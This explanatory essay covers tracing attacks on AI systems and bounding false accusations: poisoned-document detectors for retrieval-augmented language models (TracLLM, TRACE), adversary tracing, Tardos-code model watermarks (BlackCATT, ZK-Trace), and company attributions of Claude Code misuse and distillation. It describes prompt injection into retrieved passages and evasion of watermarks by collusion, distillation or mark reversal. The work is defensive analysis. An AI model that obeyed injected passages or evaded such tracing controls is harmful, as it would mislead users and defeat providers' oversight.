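Language models often answer from documents supplied with the question, and an attacker may have planted some of them. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) looks for the passages responsible for an answer already known to be wrong. It divides the documents into groups and measures how much each group contributes to that answer. It then keeps the highest-scoring groups, splits them in half and repeats until single passages remain, five by default.

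TracLLM named a fixed five passages, and that number largely determines its false positives. When an attacker had injected one instruction, it found 93% of the malicious passages, but only 24% of the passages it named were malicious. The documents averaged about 134 passages of 100 words, so roughly 3% of innocent passages were named. With five injected instructions, it found 79% of the malicious passages, and 96% of those it named were malicious. If the model had made the mistake without any attack, all five named passages would be innocent.

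These errors may not matter much for repairing an answer, since an operator loses little by leaving out a few harmless passages. In tests with three injected instructions, removing the five named passages cut the attack's success rate from between 77% and 96% to at most 3%. But banning everyone who wrote the five passages would also punish people whose passages were harmless.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, which looks for signs of an attack without needing a known wrong answer. It searches for words that strongly influence the model's answer and recur in several of the five retrieved documents, assuming that an attacker's documents all support the same claim. If such words pass a second check, TRACE raises an alarm and reports them as the answer the attacker wanted.

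The paper's headline TPR above 90% and FPR below 10% come from different settings. A balanced setting gave a TPR of about 88% and an FPR of 13.24%, while a stricter one reduced the FPR to 7.68%. If one question in a thousand involved poisoned documents, fewer than 1% of alarms in the balanced setting would be real.

Clean documents also agree with one another, particularly when they are correct. Chen and colleagues tested TRACE with three language models on 17 sets of clean documents, each with at least three passages supporting the correct answer. TRACE raised a false alarm in 20 of the 51 tests (39.22%). In 16 of those 20, the words it reported as the attacker's intended answer matched the correct answer.

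## How can the chance of accusing an innocent party be bounded?

A provider can bound the chance of a false accusation by hiding random marks in each customer's copy of a model before any attack happens. An innocent customer's marks then match the evidence only by chance, and the provider can calculate how likely a chance match of a given strength is. The bound covers only the link between the evidence and a copy, so it doesn't show whether the customer who received that copy did anything wrong.

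### A different copy for each customer

Suppose a buyer of a self-driving car works out how to deface a road sign so that the car misreads it, then defaces a real sign to fool other people's cars. The sign can help investigators work out whose car the attacker used only if each car runs a slightly different copy of the classifier, because the alteration may then fit one copy better than the rest.

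Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) proposed an early version of this idea in *Sitatapatra*. Each copy of the network has a secret key, a formula that sets limits on its internal numbers. Training keeps ordinary images within those limits, so an image that breaks them raises an alarm. Shumailov and colleagues report that investigators can typically trace a detected attack to the device on which the attacker developed it, but they can't trace an attack that raises no alarm. Detection rates ranged from zero for one-step attacks on a small digit classifier to 100% for the strongest Carlini–Wagner attacks on another network.

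Cheng, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example*, watermark each copy of a model with a random mask. They trace an attack from one altered image, with or without the original. The code released with the paper demonstrates this with 50 copies and counts only adversarial examples that also fool at least one other copy.

*Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example* (Hu, Cheng and Dou, 2024), a student project that builds on this work, explains why a mask leaves a trace. Each copy ignores its own random selection of about half of the pixel values. Changing an ignored value has no effect on that copy's answer, so an attack on the copy tends to leave those values nearly unchanged. The investigator subtracts the original image from the altered one and, for each copy, averages the size of the change over the values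 that copy ignores. The investigator then names the copy with the lowest average as the source.

*Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives every copy of a model the same main classifier and its own "tracer", a small network whose output changes sharply when the image changes slightly. The copy adds the two outputs, giving the tracer a small weight. The attack acts mostly on the tracer because it is easier to fool. The investigator runs the altered image through every tracer and measures how much higher each scores the wrong label than the probable true one. The investigator then names the copy whose tracer shows the largest gap.

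| | Fang and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in the main test | 5 | 10 |
| Accuracy by guessing | 20% | 10% |
| Accuracy, one attacker | 90% to 98% | 91% to 97% |
| Accuracy, two attackers combining copies | 50% | 56% to 85% |
| Needs the original image | No | Yes |
| Can answer "none of these" | No | No |

The range for Fang and colleagues applies to the largest tracer weight they tested for tracing, which reduced the classifier's own accuracy by less than one percentage point. Tracing accuracy fell as low as 70% with the smallest weight. They estimate that tracing accuracy would stay above 96% with ten copies of their best-performing classifier. The masks can reduce classifier accuracy more, as Hu and colleagues' copies of one CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 80.9% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for the original.

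Both methods are closed-set, meaning they always choose from among the customers, so every mistake is a false accusation. When two attackers had combined their images, Hu and colleagues' program was given the number of attackers and named a pair. In 15% to 44% of cases the pair was wrong and so included at least one innocent customer. The program would also name a customer if the attack had been made on a model from somewhere else. Cheng and colleagues likewise assume that one of the customers carried out the attack.

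The averages also include many attacks that fooled only the attacker's own copy and so would not have harmed other buyers. In one of Fang and colleagues' tests, this was true of 892 of 1,000 adversarial examples, and the method traced all of them correctly. The other 108 also fooled other buyers' copies. The method traced 81 of these correctly and named an innocent buyer for the remaining 27. Accuracy was therefore 97.3% overall but 75% for the examples that fooled other buyers' copies. With a different attack, accuracy for such examples was 94%.

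Two colluding attackers are harder to trace because their joint image must fool both copies, so it follows neither tracer closely. In Fang and colleagues' test, tracing accuracy fell from 98.0% to 50.0%. Giving each copy a different main classifier and tracer raised it to 97.5%.

A threshold would allow an answer of "none of these", but the scores would have to separate guilty copies from innocent ones very well. For Fang and colleagues' best classifier, the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of guilty and innocent copies was 0.925. At the threshold where that gap occurs, the share of guilty copies missed and the share of innocent copies matched add up to 7.5%. For their other five classifiers, the sum was between 13% and 19%. A stricter threshold would match fewer innocent copies and miss more guilty ones, but they do not report either rate at such a threshold.

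### Every extra suspect adds a chance of error

Suppose a tracing test wrongly matches an innocent copy 0.1% of the time. If an investigator applies it to *N* innocent copies and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^*N*

| Copies tested | Chance of naming at least one innocent | Error rate per copy needed for 0.1% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1 in 10,000 |
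| 100 | 9.5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 1 in 10,000,000 |

The last column divides the allowed error by the number of copies. This is the Bonferroni correction again, and it works even if the errors are not independent.

A match is also weaker evidence of guilt than the test's error rate suggests. If the attacker used one of 1,000 customers' copies and that copy is certain to match, a test with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 produces on average one correct match and about one false one, so only about half of matches are correct. If there is also a 50% chance that the attacker used no customer's copy, the expected number of correct matches falls to one half, and only about a third of matches are correct.

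Naming only the best match avoids long lists of suspects but brings back the closed-set problem. A provider also can't easily measure an error rate as low as one in a million, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about three million independent comparisons with innocent copies and no false match. The provider therefore needs marks whose error rate it can calculate.

### How a Tardos code works

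A Tardos code, named after the mathematician Gábor Tardos, makes this calculation possible because the provider chooses the marks at random and keeps the choices secret. In its simplest form, each mark is 0 or 1.

1. For each of several hundred positions, the provider draws a secret number *p* between 0 and 1, usually close to one end.
2. For each customer, it draws the mark at that position, choosing 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. It then embeds the customer's full row of marks in that customer's copy.
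3. When a leaked copy turns up, the provider reads the mark at every position.
4. It compares these marks with every customer's row. Agreement raises the customer's suspicion score, and disagreement lowers it.
5. It accuses a customer only if the score exceeds a threshold calculated from the allowed chance of a false accusation.

Sharing a rare mark is stronger evidence than sharing a common one. If the leaked copy has a 1 at some position, the score changes by

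+√[(1 − *p*) / *p*] for a customer whose mark is 1

−√[*p* / (1 − *p*)] for a customer whose mark is 0

If the leaked copy has a 0, *p* and 1 − *p* are swapped. With *p* = 0.1, a customer who shares a 1 with the leaked copy gains 3 points, and a customer who has a 0 there loses one third of a point. An innocent customer has a 10% chance of the gain and a 90% chance of the loss, so the average change is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0. The variance is 1 for any *p*. Over *n* positions, an innocent customer's score therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √*n*.

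The remaining step is to limit how often such a score gets very high. Write *N* for the number of customers, *ε* for the allowed chance of accusing any innocent one, and *B* for the most that one position can add. A standard inequality then gives a safe threshold:

*Z* = *BL*/3 + √[(*BL*/3)² + 2*nL*], where *L* = ln(*N*/*ε*)

With 512 positions, ten customers, a 0.1% allowance and *p* kept between 1/600 and 599/600, the threshold is about 198, nearly nine standard deviations above an innocent customer's average score. The customer who leaked the copy would score about 340 on average if the provider could read every mark correctly. Increasing the number of customers a hundredfold, to 1,000, raises the threshold only to about 277, because it depends on *N* only through its logarithm.

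Customers may combine their copies, for example by averaging the models' parameters, to try to blur the marks. The combined copy should normally keep the marks they share, and it may carry either version where their marks differ. Combining copies does not help them frame an innocent customer, whose marks were drawn separately at random and which they have not seen. The limit on the false-accusation rate therefore holds however they combine their copies. The positions where their marks agree still tend to give at least one of them a high score, but catching one reliably requires a code whose length grows with the square of the number of colluders.

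Tardos codes trace a leaked model, whereas the methods of Cheng and Fang start from an adversarial example. A customer's marks in a stolen classifier show which copy leaked. To show that someone used that copy to deface a road sign, an investigator would also need evidence such as unfinished versions of the attack stored on a computer that held the copy, records of the queries that produced the attack, or an alteration that fits that copy much better than any other copy.

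### BlackCATT

A provider may be unable to inspect a suspicious model's internals, particularly if the model runs as an online service. *BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the code into the model's answers. The method is for federated learning, the kind of joint training for which Rose and colleagues built UTrace. A central computer, the aggregator, combines the organisations' updates and sends each organisation its own copy of the model.

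All copies learn unusual answers to the same trigger images. The aggregator draws each copy's label for each trigger at random, using secret probabilities. To trace a model, an investigator sends it the triggers and updates every organisation's suspicion score after each answer. The threshold has the same form as the one above but no term for the number of organisations, so its error allowance applies to each organisation separately. To keep the overall risk at 0.1% with 1,000 organisations, the investigator would have to set that allowance to one in a million. Checking the scores after every answer and stopping at the first one above the threshold would increase the risk of error.

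Merging neural networks can also break the rule that a combined copy should keep one of its makers' marks, because the merged network may answer a trigger with a label that none of the colluders had. In a test with 20 organisations and a CIFAR-10 classifier, Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found that averaging two ordinary watermarked copies kept the classifier accurate but destroyed much of the watermark. BlackCATT trains the copies so that a mixture still gives useful answers, and adjusts the trigger images during training. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues report that this worked on several architectures and datasets, including after fine-tuning and pruning. When merging damages a watermark, the main effect is that guilty organisations escape, and an innocent organisation's random labels don't become more likely to match.

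### ZK-Trace

*ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, 2026) applies a Tardos code to stations that monitor interference with satellite navigation. The stations share a classifier that recognises jamming and spoofing. Anyone with a leaked copy could test which signals it fails to recognise, so the operator wants to know which station leaked it.

The operator embeds 512 secret marks in the scaling parameters of each station's copy. The total chance of falsely naming any station is limited to 1 in 1,000 per investigation. That limit covers all ten stations and two tests, one for leaking and one for signs that a station has tried to reverse its marks. Dividing it equally gives each test of each station a false-positive limit of 1 in 20,000.

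ZK-Trace then uses the marks read from a particular leaked copy to calculate an upper bound on the chance that any innocent station would exceed the threshold. It makes a certified accusation only if the bound is within the budget. A score above the threshold without a passing bound is an "uncertified lead", and if no score is high enough, the result is "no certified evidence". ZK-Trace can therefore decline to name anyone, unlike the methods based on adversarial examples.

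Karim and colleagues tested models trained on real interference recordings, divided among ten simulated stations, and on CIFAR-10. They tested each copy on its own and the average of every pair.

| Data | Single copies traced | Pairs traced | Innocent stations named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | 60 of 60 | 270 of 270 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 of 100 | 442 of 450 | 0 |
| Total | 160 of 160 | 712 of 720 | 0 |

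A pair counts as traced if the program names at least one of the two stations and no innocent one. In a separate test on sampled coalitions, a rival code designed for error-free reading accused an innocent station in half the cases, while ZK-Trace accused none. When eight stations combined their copies, the 512-mark version traced at most 15% of coalitions, but it still accused no innocent station.

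The tests alone couldn't confirm the budget, since no errors in 880 investigations would be consistent with an error rate of about 0.3%, even if the investigations were independent. The guarantee comes from the mathematics, which assumes that each innocent station's marks still look like fresh random draws once the evidence and the secret probabilities are known. If somebody who has seen a station's marks shapes the evidence to match them, the calculated bound no longer applies. Karim and colleagues write that a passing calculation does not prove that this assumption holds in practice.

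The simulated stations also all come from one measurement campaign, while real ones would have different receivers and surroundings. When Karim and colleagues simulated a change of receiver, their ability to single out exactly one leaker fell towards chance. They advise rechecking the calculation on copies from new sites.

Distillation, in which a thief trains a new model to imitate the stolen one, erased the marks in the scaling parameters and left the new model about 80% accurate. A second version of ZK-Trace puts 2,048 marks in the network's internal responses to fixed inputs. Those marks survived in all 20 tests in which the new model imitated the internal responses, and in 19 of 20 when it also had a different architecture. When the new model learned only from the stolen model's outputs, the marks disappeared every time. This version also lowers the accuracy of each station's copy by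 4.8 percentage points on the navigation data and 6.1 on CIFAR-10.

A station can also attack its own marks directly. Karim and colleagues tried to reverse one set and scramble the other, and 5 of 20 copies escaped both tests. With twice as much computation, all 20 escaped, but with four times as much, the reversal became so complete that the tampering test caught all of them. As with distillation, the attack could hide the guilty station, but no innocent station was flagged at any stage.

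### A copy is not a culprit

A correct match identifies the copy that leaked, but not who leaked it. The customer who received the copy may have sold it, or a thief or employee may have taken it. Suppose the code identifies the wrong copy 0.1% of the time, but one in ten leaked copies was stolen from the customer. Accusing the customer every time would then be wrong in about 10% of cases, and a more accurate code would barely reduce that.

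A leak by the issuer can also implicate an innocent recipient. In ZK-Trace, the operator's server holds every copy it sends out, so a leak from the server looks exactly like a leak from the station that received the copy. The operator commits to each station's marks in a sealed record before any dispute, which prevents it from swapping in different marks later, but an operator that knows the original marks can still embed them in another copy. Karim and colleagues assume an honest operator and suggest signed delivery receipts as further evidence. A receipt would prove that the station received its copy, but the operator would still have that copy too.

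ZK-Trace also gives each station a private credential. In a dispute, the station can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds the credential without revealing it. This stops an outsider from posing as the station, but it doesn't show that the station is innocent, because a station that leaked its copy also holds a valid credential.

Framing somebody may be easier when the evidence is an adversarial example. An attacker who can use another customer's copy, for example by borrowing or renting their car, can compute the attack on it. The trace would then correctly lead to that copy and incriminate its owner. With Hu and colleagues' masks, the attacker might only need to query the other copy to learn which pixel values it ignores, then leave those values unchanged in an attack made elsewhere. That copy would get the lowest score and be named.

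Even within one organisation, the marks can't show which of two employees leaked a copy they both use, because either would leak the same marks. Similarly, Choi and colleagues proved that different attackers can produce identical attacks.

A limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of a false accusation applies to each investigation separately, so a provider that conducts 1,000 investigations could have up to a 63% chance of making at least one false accusation if the errors are independent. Karim and colleagues note that repeated investigations also need a limit on the total chance. The provider has to decide in advance what counts as one investigation. Otherwise, it could reread the same leaked copy with different settings until a name appears, and each rereading would add to the chance of a false accusation without being recorded.

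### Public attributions by AI companies

AI companies that publicly name the people behind an attack rely on account and network records rather than marked copies. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that attackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. It assessed with "high confidence" that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. Its report described how the attackers worked but not the evidence linking them to the Chinese state. Security researchers also criticised it for omitting technical indicators, such as network addresses and file signatures, that other organisations could have checked against their own records.

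Accusations of model copying have varied in strength. In January 2025, OpenAI said only that it was reviewing indications that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It expressed high confidence, citing matching network addresses, details recorded with each request, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but it didn't publish the underlying records. Much of the criticism concerned whether AI companies that train on other people's work should complain about copying, and how much the named companies had gained, rather than whether Anthropic had identified them correctly.

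None of these statements gave an error rate. "High confidence" describes an analyst's judgement of the evidence, and it could correspond to one mistake in ten or one in a thousand. Combining several kinds of evidence can make a mistake very unlikely, but only if they are independent. For instance, two companies that both see traffic from the same commercial proxy service may repeat one error rather than confirm each other's findings.

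The campaign and the individual accounts also need separate error rates. If 1% of the 24,000 accounts had belonged to unconnected customers, 240 innocent customers would have been accused of fraud, even if Anthropic had named the right three companies. Conversely, all the accounts could have been fraudulent, but some could have belonged to resellers with other clients. An employee's account doesn't by itself show that the company ordered its use, just as a marked copy doesn't by itself show who leaked it.

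An AI company could estimate its error rates by giving its analysts past cases with known answers, mixed with cases involving legitimate heavy users, resellers, and customers who share network addresses. The analysts would not be told which cases were which, and would need to be allowed to answer "unknown". Few state-sponsored attacks have confirmed answers, so the test could measure errors in judging accounts much more precisely than errors in naming governments. An outside reviewer with access to the private records could check the reasoning in a single case without publishing details that would help attackers. This review would test whether the evidence supports the accusation, but not how often similar evidence points to the wrong party.
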